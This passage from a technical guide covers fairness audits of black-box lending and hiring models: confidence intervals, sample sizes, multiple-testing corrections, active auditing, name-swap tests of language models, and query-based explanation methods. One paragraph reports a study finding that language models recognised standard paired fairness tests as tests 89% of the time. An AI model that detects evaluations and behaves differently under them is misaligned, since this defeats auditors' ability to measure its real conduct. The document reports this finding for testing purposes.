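The model passes if the interval lies wholly inside the permitted range and fails if it lies wholly outside. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", which Huang and Hooker do not count as a pass.

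Ferrara and colleagues prefer to test whether the gap is zero, because they consider fixed thresholds arbitrary and say they ignore group size. In their experiments on the COMPAS data, a threshold of 10 points flagged one small group in roughly half of 20 random splits, while their test gave the same result in every split. This is a good reason to put an interval around a measured gap before comparing it with a threshold, but a weaker reason to abandon tolerances, since the interval already accounts for group size and a test against zero would still flag trivial gaps in large groups.

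*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests choosing the starting assumption according to who is testing. An outside auditor who wants to prove a violation can assume the model is within tolerance and look for evidence against that. An organisation that wants to show its own model is fair should assume the opposite. The lender is in the second position, because it needs a reason to trust the model before using it.

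### How many cases the test needs

The lender should calculate the sample size before it pays for any queries. It first chooses the smallest gap it wants to be able to detect and the power of the test, which is the probability of detecting such a gap if it exists. The usual choice is 80%. For true positive rates, the formula is:

- Repayers needed in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) ÷ (true gap − tolerance)²

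The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval and the 0.84 to 80% power. The tolerance in the formula is zero if the lender wants to detect any gap at all. If the true rates are 85% and 80%, the lender needs 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 repayers in each group. Only 70% of group B's borrowers repay, so the lender needs about 1,290 borrowers from that group. In an example with US census data, Singh and colleagues found that testing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as testing selection rates.

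Showing that a gap is above or below a tolerance usually takes many more cases, because what matters is the distance between the true gap and the tolerance:

| What the lender wants to show | True positive rates | Repayers in each group | Borrowers from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | 85% and 80% | 900 | 1,290 |
| The gap is above 5 points | 85% and 78% | 5,870 | 8,380 |
| The gap is below 5 points | 85% and 83% | 2,340 | 3,350 |

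The lender has only 700 repayers in group B, but the 2,400 in group A partly make up for this, and it has about an 85% chance of detecting a five-point gap. But a model with a true gap of two points, well within the five-point target, would have slightly less than an even chance of passing. A lender that treats every undecided result as a failure will therefore reject many acceptable models, usually because a group is small.

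More data would not easily settle the other two targets. If the results stayed the same, the lender would need about 67,000 borrowers to bring the whole interval for the impact ratio above 0.80, and about 97,000 to bring the whole interval for accuracy above 80%. It can't collect that many, so it will have to decide knowing that both results are borderline.

When the lender pays for each query or has to collect new cases, it can save money by choosing how many people to test from each group. Singh and colleagues show that the best split is proportional to how much the measure varies within each group. For rates of 85% and 80%, this means taking about 46% of the borrowers from group A. The lender would then need about 2,420 borrowers in total to detect the gap, compared with 3,540 at its present ratio of three to one. It can take the expected rates from the supplier's test report or a small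 pilot.

### Small and overlapping groups

The formulas are unreliable for very small groups. If the model approves all 12 members of a group, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to approve everyone like them. Ferrara and colleagues therefore switch to a Bayesian method when either the group or everyone outside it has fewer than 30 approvals or fewer than 30 refusals.

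The Bayesian method starts with a neutral assumption about the possible selection rates and updates it with the observed counts. A computer draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates, one rate for the group and one for everyone else, and calculates the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of these gaps forms the interval. For the group of 12, the plausible selection rates run from 75% to almost 100%. If the model had approved six of the 12, they would run from 25% to 75%. That range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be much use.

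Some groups are too small for any disadvantage to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a model refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least six members of a group of ten for the difference to be significant. If it refuses 90% of people, as a tool that screens job applicants might, the group must have at least 35 members, even if the model refuses all of them.

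Small groups can also distort a summary of the whole model. Suppose a lender divides its applicants into 20 groups of 50, and the true selection rate is 70% in every group. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically be about 24 points apart, giving an impact ratio of about 0.7. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common summaries of disparity exaggerate differences in this way. It also warns against leaving out small groups, because this excludes people who may already be marginalised. The lender can instead report the small groups' results with wide intervals, combine several years of data or collect extra cases.

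The formula for a gap assumes that the two groups share no members, so the lender can compare women born abroad with everyone else, but not with all women. To see whether sex and birthplace combine to produce a disadvantage, it can compare four separate groups: women born abroad, women born in the country, men born abroad and men born in the country.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. If a lender makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of flagging a fair result, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

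The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false flag by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5% across 20 comparisons, each must meet a 0.25% standard, which makes the intervals about 50% wider. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) does not cover overlapping groups because they need more care. The correction still works for them, but it can be stricter than necessary, which makes real gaps harder to find.

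The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false flags among the flagged groups. The analyst calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the group's gap were within the tolerance. Suppose that five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The analyst compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value below its limit is 0.028, so the lender flags that group and the two with smaller p-values, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the group with the smallest.

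According to *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), the procedure works in large samples for separate groups, and for overlapping groups if each person's result has two possible values, such as approved or refused. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same procedure and uses the term "false flagging rate" for the share it controls. If no group has an excessive gap, every flag is false, so the rate equals the chance of flagging at least one group, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out.

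Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for groups to examine more closely. Bonferroni is safer if the lender plans to accuse the supplier of breach of contract. Neither correction is necessary when the lender accepts a model only if every group passes its own equivalence test. If one group's gap is really too large, the chance of accepting the model can't exceed the chance that this group passes by mistake. The drawback is that the lender is more likely to reject a good model, because it must pass every test.

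### Choosing queries by what earlier answers leave uncertain

A tester limited to a few hundred queries can use the answers to earlier queries to choose the next one. Suppose a lender knows that a model approves everyone whose income reaches a certain cut-off, and that the cut-off is a whole number of thousands between €1,000 and €64,000. The lender first queries the model about an applicant who earns €32,000. Approval would mean that the cut-off is €32,000 or less, and either answer would rule out half of the possibilities. Repeating this halving finds the exact cut-off in six queries. The lender can then work out the selection rate for any group from its members' incomes, without querying the model again.

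*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) develops the theory of this approach, called active auditing, for the selection-rate gap. The auditor starts with a family of models that could be behind the API and discards those that contradict the answers so far. The auditor then finds the largest and smallest possible gap among the remaining models, and chooses the query that would leave the least work if it got its least helpful answer. When the largest and smallest gaps are close enough together, the auditor stops and reports their midpoint.

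Halving the error takes about four times as many random queries. For simple families of models, active auditing can need far fewer queries. Finding the exact best query takes too much computation in practice, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster algorithm that needs only somewhat more queries.

Yan and Zhang's method also offers some protection against cheating. After an ordinary audit, a supplier could change how its model treats people the auditor did not ask about. Their auditor keeps asking until every model that fits the answers has nearly the same gap, so a supplier that keeps those answers unchanged can't alter the gap much. This guarantee holds only if the new model belongs to the family the auditor assumed.

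No auditor can list every model as complex as a large language model. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, therefore use surrogate models to represent the possibilities. Their method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), estimates the AUC gap:

1. The auditor collects cases with known outcomes and groups, and queries the black box on a small, balanced selection.
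2. It trains two surrogates to reproduce the scores received so far, within a small margin. It pushes one towards the largest AUC gap that fits those scores and the other towards the smallest.
3. If the two gaps are close enough, it stops and reports the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, it finds the remaining cases on which the surrogates disagree most, queries the black box on a batch of them and returns to step 2. Weights keep the batches from drifting too far from the original mix of groups and outcomes.

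Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two tasks, each with about 50,000 cases. In the first, they trained a hate-speech detector to be biased, with an AUC gap of about 0.14 between comments about white and Black people. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classified people as professors or not from short biographies, with a gap of 0.02 to 0.045 between men and women. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which picks cases at random but keeps each group's share constant. The table gives the number of queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below the permitted level.

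| Task | Permitted error in the AUC gap | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings are large at the strict level and much smaller at the looser one. The figures for stratified sampling are also uncertain, with the 95% interval around 5,956 running from 1,268 to 7,652. For GPT-4.1-mini, the looser level means very little, because a guess of no gap would have been within 0.05 of the truth without any queries.

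An auditor would also struggle to know when to stop. Hartmann and colleagues could measure the error because they had scored all the cases in advance, but an auditor has only the range between the two surrogates. On the hate-speech task, the main version's range contained the true gap 95% of the time. On GPT-4.1-mini, it did so only 33% of the time, and a second version's range did so 37% of the time, probably because the small surrogates imitated the larger model poorly. The misses averaged only about 0.01, but the lender can't use this range in place of a confidence interval when deciding whether a model passes.

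BAFA reduces the number of queries an auditor needs, but not the number of labelled cases. It estimates the gap among cases the auditor has already collected, each of which needs a known outcome and group. The lender can score all 4,000 of its borrowers at €0.50 each, or €2,000 in total. BAFA might come close to the same answer for a few hundred euros, plus several hours on a specialised processor for each run, but the uncertainty from having only 4,000 borrowers would remain. The method makes more sense for a journalist or regulator with many labelled cases and a tight limit on queries, or for repeated checks of an expensive model.

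*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) extended active auditing to measure the largest gap in selection rates among several groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the supplier returns only the differences between the model's decisions. For two groups, +1 means that the model approved the first person and refused the second, and 0 means that it treated them alike. The auditor sends a query only when the answer would rule out some of the remaining possibilities. An answer of 0 doesn't show whether the model approved or refused both people, so the auditor learns less that would help it copy the model.

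Ajarra and Basu tested the method on models they had trained on three public data sets, including one with four groups. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally well below that of random sampling. An auditor that reconstructed the whole model sometimes had even lower error, close to zero, when the true model was among the candidates it considered. On the COMPAS data, the new method's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's, a difference too small to matter to any lender. A query about four groups involves four people, so a supplier that charges per person would charge four times as much for it as for a query about one person. The main obstacle is that the supplier would have to build a service that answers such queries.

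### Language models: repeated runs and graded text

A general language model can give different answers to the same application because it chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hartmann and colleagues set it to zero, scored each biography once and stored the results. This makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how much the answers would vary at the settings a live system uses. Even at zero, answers can differ slightly, because the supplier's computers process requests in changing batches, which causes small rounding differences that can change which word the model chooses.

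Suppose that a lender tests such a model on 300 borrowers who repaid. It approves 60% of them every time and the other 40% in half of the runs, so the true positive rate is 80%. The standard error now has two parts:

- Standard error = √((variance between borrowers + variance between runs ÷ runs per borrower) ÷ number of borrowers)

In this example, the variance between borrowers is 0.06 and the variance between runs is 0.10.

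| Test | Queries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 borrowers, one run each | 300 | 2.3 points |
| 300 borrowers, five runs each | 1,500 | 1.6 points |
| 1,500 borrowers, one run each | 1,500 | 1.0 point |

Adding new borrowers makes the estimate more precise than repeating runs on the same ones does, though repeating runs also helps. An analyst who treated the 1,500 answers about 300 borrowers as 1,500 separate cases would report a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 1.6, and might see a gap between groups where there is none. Repeated runs on part of the test set are still useful because they show that the results for two in five creditworthy applicants depend on luck. The lender should report that share for each group, since a model can approve groups at equal rates yet treat one far less consistently.

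The lender also has to turn text into something it can count, and the easiest way is to require a fixed format. Hartmann and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini return a confidence score for each of 28 occupations, with the scores adding up to 100. These scores can be used to rank people, which is enough to compute the AUC, but a stated confidence of 80 does not mean the model is right 80% of the time.

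Some answers will be refusals or impossible to interpret, and leaving them out can hide a gap. Suppose each group has 500 repayers, and the model gives no usable answer for 10 in group A and 60 in group B. It approves 400 in group A and 352 in group B. The approval rates are 82% and 80% among usable answers, but 80% and 70% among all repayers. If the live system sends unusable answers to a loan officer, the lender should report them as a separate outcome.

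When the model writes free text, such as a summary of an application for a loan officer, someone has to judge whether it is accurate. Human graders should follow written criteria without knowing the applicant's group. Because human grading is slow, many organisations use a second language model instead, but its mistakes affect the measured accuracy. Suppose the automated grader accepts 90% of accurate summaries and wrongly accepts 20% of inaccurate ones. If 80% of summaries are accurate in group A and 70% in group B, the measured accuracy will be 76% and 69%, a gap of 7 points instead of 10.

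A grader can also create a false gap between groups. If 80% of summaries in each group are accurate, but the grader accepts only 80% of the accurate ones in group B, measured accuracy would be 76% for A and 68% for B. The grader might wrongly reject summaries in group B because they quote applicants who write in a second language. Grading more summaries in the same way would make the lender more confident that the false gap is real.

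The lender can correct this by having people grade a random sample from each group. Suppose the automated grader accepts 68% of 2,000 summaries from group B. On a separate sample of 200, people's acceptance rate is 12 percentage points higher than the grader's, so the corrected rate is 80%. The 95% interval is about ±6.3 points, mostly because the correction is based on only 200 summaries. The human grades alone would have given ±5.5 points, so a grader this poor adds no precision. A grader that accepted 95% of accurate summaries and only 5% of inaccurate ones would narrow the interval to about ±3.6 points.

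## Changing one feature at a time: paired and generated tests

A model may approve one group less often because it responds to sex or ethnic origin, or because the groups differ in income, debts and work history. The gap in approval rates does not show the cause. In a paired test, the lender checks for the first cause by sending the model two applications that differ only in a chosen feature. The lender doesn't need to know who repaid, so it can also use the applications of people it refused.

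### How a paired test works

1. Draw a base case at random from real past applications.
2. Make a copy and change the protected attribute. If the form has no field for it, change a signal of it, such as the applicant's title or first name.
3. Keep everything else the same, apart from details that would contradict the change.
4. Send both applications to the same version of the model, with the same settings.
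5. Compare the two outputs within each pair, then analyse the differences across all pairs.

Social scientists developed this method to study human decisions. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues report 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer.

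Field researchers often have to vary more than the tested feature between paired résumés, because an employer might notice two that are otherwise identical. If a model keeps no memory of earlier queries, testers can give it two résumés that differ only in the tested feature, which makes each comparison more precise.

Suppose the lender's model reads the whole application form, including the applicant's title. The lender draws 500 applications and sends each one to the model twice, once with "Mr" and once with "Ms".

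| | Model approves "Ms" | Model refuses "Ms" |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves "Mr" | 330 | 29 |
| Model refuses "Mr" | 13 | 128 |

The model approves 359 of the "Mr" versions (71.8%) and 343 of the "Ms" versions (68.6%), a gap of 3.2 points. In 458 pairs the two decisions match, so these pairs show no preference either way. If the title made no difference on average, the other 42 pairs should split about evenly, but 29 favour the man and 13 favour the woman. McNemar's test measures how surprising that split is:

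- Test statistic = (|29 − 13| − 1)² ÷ (29 + 13) = 225 ÷ 42 = 5.4

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, so the difference is statistically significant at the usual level. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.7 to 5.7 points. An analyst who wrongly treated the 1,000 versions as unrelated people would get an interval of −2.5 to 8.9 points and might miss the effect.

The lender should also report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose decisions differ. Here it is 42 ÷ 500, or 8.4%. If 21 of those pairs had favoured the man and 21 the woman, the gap would be zero, but the decision for about one applicant in twelve would still depend on a title. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models. Changing the name changed the summary's assessment of the candidate, but did not consistently favour any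 group. Some flips may be random variation between runs, so the lender should also send some applications twice unchanged and compare the flip rates.

### Software that searches for failures

Past applications cover only a small part of what an applicant might enter, so some testing tools generate further cases. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes an early one called Themis. The user lists the input fields and their possible values. Themis fills in a form at random, tries other values of the feature being tested and checks whether the decision changes. It repeats this until it can estimate the share of forms with a changed decision to within a margin the user sets. If the share is about 8% and the user wants a margin of two percentage points with 95% confidence, Themis needs about 710 forms (1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 0.02²).

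In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a bank's software approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. The approval rates are equal, but switching an applicant from green to purple would often change the decision. The researchers tested 20 systems, 12 of them from work on avoiding discrimination. Some techniques meant to remove discrimination failed badly, in the worst case for 98% of inputs in one part of the range.

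Random forms waste queries when failures are rare. A later survey with the same title, *Fairness Testing* (2022), credits a tool called AEQUITAS with the first two-phase search. According to *Fairway* (2020), AEQUITAS starts by sampling at random, then makes small changes to each failure it finds to look for others nearby. If a man and a woman who both earn €31,000 get different decisions, it might next try them both at €30,500 and both at €31,500.

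*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), from IBM researchers, describes a different search. It approximates the model's decision on one case with simple conditions, such as "income above €30,000", and then reverses a condition to reach a case that the model may handle differently. Across 12 benchmarks, it found about 3.7 times as many failures as Themis. The later IBM tool from Aggarwal and colleagues is designed for coverage. It trains a decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions, as a surrogate for the model and generates equal numbers of realistic cases for every path through the tree. On average, its cases covered 50% more paths than random data.

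The number of failures these searches find does not measure how common failures are. Suppose the applicant's sex changes the decision for 1% of real applicants, all of them close to the cut-off. A random sample of 1,000 applications would contain about ten of these applicants, but a guided search of 1,000 cases might find 300 failures because it keeps testing cases near the cut-off. So a model with 300 discovered failures is not necessarily worse than one with 100.

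Themis does estimate a rate, but it draws every possible value equally often, so the forms it generates may include 19-year-olds with half a million euros in savings. To learn the rate among its own applicants, the lender needs a random sample of them, like the 500 pairs above.

*Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) points out that a search that finds nothing does not prove the model is fair. If none of 500 randomly chosen pairs had flipped, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.6% (with 95% confidence), or 600 people in every 100,000.

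### Relations that should hold

The lender can use generated cases to check other rules that a sensible model should follow. For example, a higher income should not lower a credit score if everything else stays the same. The lender can raise the income on an application in steps and look for any fall in the score. Suppose the score climbs to 640 at €40,000 and drops to 615 at €42,000. The lender can see that something is wrong without knowing the right score. Perhaps the supplier's training data contained only a few borrowers earning €42,000, and several of them happened to default.

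Software engineers call such rules metamorphic relations. Aggarwal and colleagues test text models by checking that a typing error, a change of tense or a paraphrase does not change the classification. Their tool makes paraphrases by translating a sentence into 20 other languages and back. For forecasting models, it checks that shuffling dated records does not change the forecast.

The lender should discuss its list of relations with the supplier before testing, because some plausible ones are false. For example, an extra credit card may be a good sign in someone with no debts but a bad sign in someone who has borrowed to the limit on every card.

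### Name-swap audits of language models in hiring

Language models take free text as input, so they receive names and other signals of identity directly. Researchers have run many paired tests on models that screen job applicants, and the results differ even on which groups the models favour.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions and examined the top 10% for each job. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. But these white names were more common in written text than the Black names, in line with the groups' shares of the US population. When the researchers used equally common names, Black names had the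 advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

The share of significant tests also does not show how large the gap is. Wilson, Kang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2024 data to measure it in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). When one of the models chose the top 50 résumés from white and Black men, the average impact ratio was 0.76. The ratio fell below 0.80 in 55% of screenings, but below 0.67 in only 21%.

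Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found an advantage in the other direction. They took the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight language models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than white ones. They checked one model further, and the pattern remained when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct biases, may be the cause.

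*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that a model can pass a simple test and fail a realistic one. With short prompts that warned against bias, the four openly available models tested showed gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. When the researchers added details such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gaps rose to as much as 12 points in some settings, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where one model's decision flipped, its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

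Gao and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applicants for each. The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, selected white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones. It treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs and favoured the white name in 953 of them. The 13 models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one older model, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities. The two studies used different tasks, and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5, so the year of release may not explain the reversal by itself.

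In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026) reported that names had almost no effect. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as, or larger than, any racial or gender difference they measured. Their lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one that an earlier study of charitable aid reported.

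The models also detected the usual test. When ranking applications side by side, they gave every candidate the same rank if the applications were identical or differed only in a hobby. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications that varied in quality but were equally good overall for each racial group. Without being asked, the models identified these as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

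In a November 2026 paper, Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés by changing the name, title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, each acting as a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert, estimated salaries that were on average 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The models' lists of recommended jobs differed much less by gender.

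These studies used different models, names, prompts and outputs, so nobody can trace the disagreement to one cause. A lender that uses a language model should run paired tests with its own instructions, forms and output format rather than rely on any of these studies as evidence about its own system. It should also include control pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and add a known penalty to some of the results to check that its analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran added known penalties to their triage rankings, and reliably detected large ones but not ones as small as the effects in dispute.

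### What a paired test can miss

A name signals several things at once. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of fairness tests for AI agents, warns that names that signal race also signal social class. First names also go in and out of fashion, so replacing "Doris" with "Chloe" makes an applicant seem younger. The lender can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and matching them on typical age and social background.

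Other signals of the same identity may give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and direct statements of race or gender, using 14.8 million requests to three models for advice on health, pay and the law. The gap between Black and white users changed size with the signal and sometimes reversed. The choice of signal affected the answers more than the choice of group did. If a test changed only names, a finding of "no racial bias" therefore applies only to names.

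Changed records can also describe combinations that are rare in real life. If the lender changes an applicant's age from 24 to 61 but leaves the work history at two years, the model scores a combination that may never have appeared in its training data. The result is poor evidence of how it treats real 61-year-olds. Lengthening the work history would make the record plausible, but the test would then change two features. Gaebler and colleagues avoided some contradictions by removing mentions of husbands, wives and parenthood from the applications.

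The most serious limit concerns features that are more common in one group than another. Suppose a model never receives an applicant's group but gives great weight to the time spent at the current address. Among the lender's past borrowers who repaid, it produces these results:

| Time at address | Group A: approved | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 1,728 of 1,920 (90%) | 315 of 350 (90%) |
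| Less than three years | 240 of 480 (50%) | 175 of 350 (50%) |
| All who repaid | 1,968 of 2,400 (82%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

Changing an applicant's group while keeping the address history the same does not change the model's decision, so the model passes every paired test with a flip rate of zero. But the true positive rates differ by 12 points between the groups, and the lender's limit is five. Members of group B who would repay are more likely to be refused because they have moved more recently.

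Removing names does not solve this problem for language models either. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from their applications, the impact ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates in the alumni network of a historically Black college, even on résumés without names.

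Once the lender has found a gap between groups, it can still use paired tests to investigate it. It can change the time at address from one year to four in refused applications, leave everything else the same and count how many are then approved, which is also how counterfactual explanations work. If the feature has a large effect, the lender should check whether it predicts repayment well enough to justify the gap.

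### Whether race or sex can change alone

Some critics argue that paired tests rely on a mistaken idea of what race and sex are. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made this argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). A paired test treats race as one entry in a record, which a tester can switch while the person stays otherwise the same. Kohler-Hausmann regards race as a social category that consists partly of the circumstances and treatment that go with it. If so, a tester cannot change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to sex and machine learning in 2020.

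Suppose a woman's loan application shows a two-year career break to care for a child. The lender changes "Ms" to "Mr" and keeps the break. If the model penalises career breaks heavily, it rejects both versions and the test finds no discrimination. But women take most such breaks, and the penalty may be one of the main ways the model disadvantages them. Keeping the break in both versions assumes that it is unrelated to sex.

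One reply is that the experiment changes only what the decision-maker perceives, the approach James Greiner and Donald Rubin took in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). A tester can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a form, and the model receives only the form. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, offers another reply by treating race as a combination of elements, such as dialect, neighbourhood and social status, some of which a researcher can vary separately. The researcher then has to specify which element the experiment changed.

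Critics can answer that someone still has to decide which elements belong to race or sex and which are legitimate grounds for a decision. That choice depends on a view of what fair treatment requires, which an experiment cannot provide.

The replies are convincing on the narrow point that the test can show whether the title affects the output. If 29 of 42 flipped decisions favour "Mr", that is evidence of such an effect, regardless of how sex is understood. The replies do not establish that a model that passes the test treats women and men fairly. The lender can make its assumption explicit by running two versions of the test, one that changes only the title and one that also removes the career break. If only the second version changes the decision, the credit committee has to decide whether a career break is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

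## Explaining decisions from inputs and outputs alone

A paired test checks whether a chosen feature affects the decision. When a refused applicant asks for reasons, the lender has to start from the decision and find the features that led to it. Several methods do this using only queries to the model, but they differ greatly in how many queries they need and can produce different explanations for the same applicant.

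### Who needs an explanation, and how to tell if it is any good

The lender's analysts want explanations to help them find faults in the model, so they need to know what it relies on across thousands of cases. A loan officer deciding whether to override a score needs to know what led to that score. A refused applicant needs to know which personal data counted against them so they can correct a mistake, contest the decision or apply again later. A chart of the average effect of debt on 4,000 borrowers helps the analysts but shows the applicant very little about why they were refused.

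The lender can set targets for explanations as it does for accuracy and fairness:

| Measure | How to test it | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the explanation matches what the model does | Use the explanation to predict the model's decision on new cases, then query the model | At least 95% agreement in each group |
| Stability: the same case gets the same explanation | Generate it 20 times for one application | Same two main reasons in at least 19 runs |
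| Correct use: people make better decisions with it | Give officers past cases with known outcomes, some with explanations and some without | More of the model's errors corrected, and no more of its correct outputs overturned |

An explanation can meet the first two targets and fail the third. Suppose officers review 1,000 past cases, of which the model got 800 right and 200 wrong. Without explanations, they override 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, so they correct 80 errors and introduce 80 new ones. With explanations, they override 45% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, so they correct 90 errors but introduce 160 new ones.

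People trained in statistics can also misuse explanation tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) interviewed and surveyed data scientists who used common ones. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

### Methods that describe the whole model

Permutation importance estimates how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature. The analyst shuffles one column of the test set, such as debt, so that each borrower gets someone else's figure, and runs the model again. If accuracy falls from 80.25% to 78%, debt has an importance of 2.25 percentage points. The analyst then restores the column and shuffles the next. For 4,000 borrowers and 20 features, shuffling every column once takes 80,000 queries, which cost €40,000 at €0.50 each, so the lender would probably use a smaller sample.

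Partial dependence shows how the average score changes with a feature. The analyst sets everyone's debt to zero and records the average score, then does the same at €2,000, €4,000 and so on. With 500 borrowers and ten levels of debt, this takes 5,000 queries. The curve can hide opposite effects. If a second credit card adds 20 points for half of the borrowers and subtracts 20 for the rest, the average does not change. Plotting a separate line for each borrower reveals the difference and needs no further queries.

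A global surrogate, often a decision tree, imitates the black box across all cases. It serves a different purpose from the surrogates that choose queries in active auditing. The lender already has scores for its 4,000 borrowers, so it can train the tree on 3,000 and test it on the other 1,000 without querying the model again. Suppose the tree makes the same decision as the model in 92% of the test cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a tree that approved everyone would agree with the model about 70% of the time. The lender should also check each group separately. Agreement of 94% in group A and 86% in group B could still average 92%, but the tree would be a poor guide to how the model treats group B.

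### Methods that explain one decision

For example, an applicant has an income of €30,000 and debts of €9,000. The model gives a score of 580, and the lender's cut-off is 600.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the application, gets a score for each and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then looks for the formula that minimises:

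- Sum over all copies of (black-box score − formula's score)² × closeness to the original, plus a penalty for using many features

For this applicant, the formula might show that each extra €1,000 of debt lowers the score by about 11 points and each extra €1,000 of income raises it by 3.5. LIME's standard software sends 5,000 queries per explanation by default, so explaining one refused loan would cost the lender €2,500.

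SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the features. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the score depends only on income and debt, and that the reference is a borrower with an income of €40,000, debts of €5,000 and a score of 640. The tester needs two more scores, each mixing the two people's details:

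- Applicant's income and reference debt: 625
- Reference income and applicant's debt: 615

The effect of each feature depends on which one the tester changes first, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 640 to 625 = −15 | 625 to 580 = −45 |
| Debt, then income | 615 to 580 = −35 | 640 to 615 = −25 |
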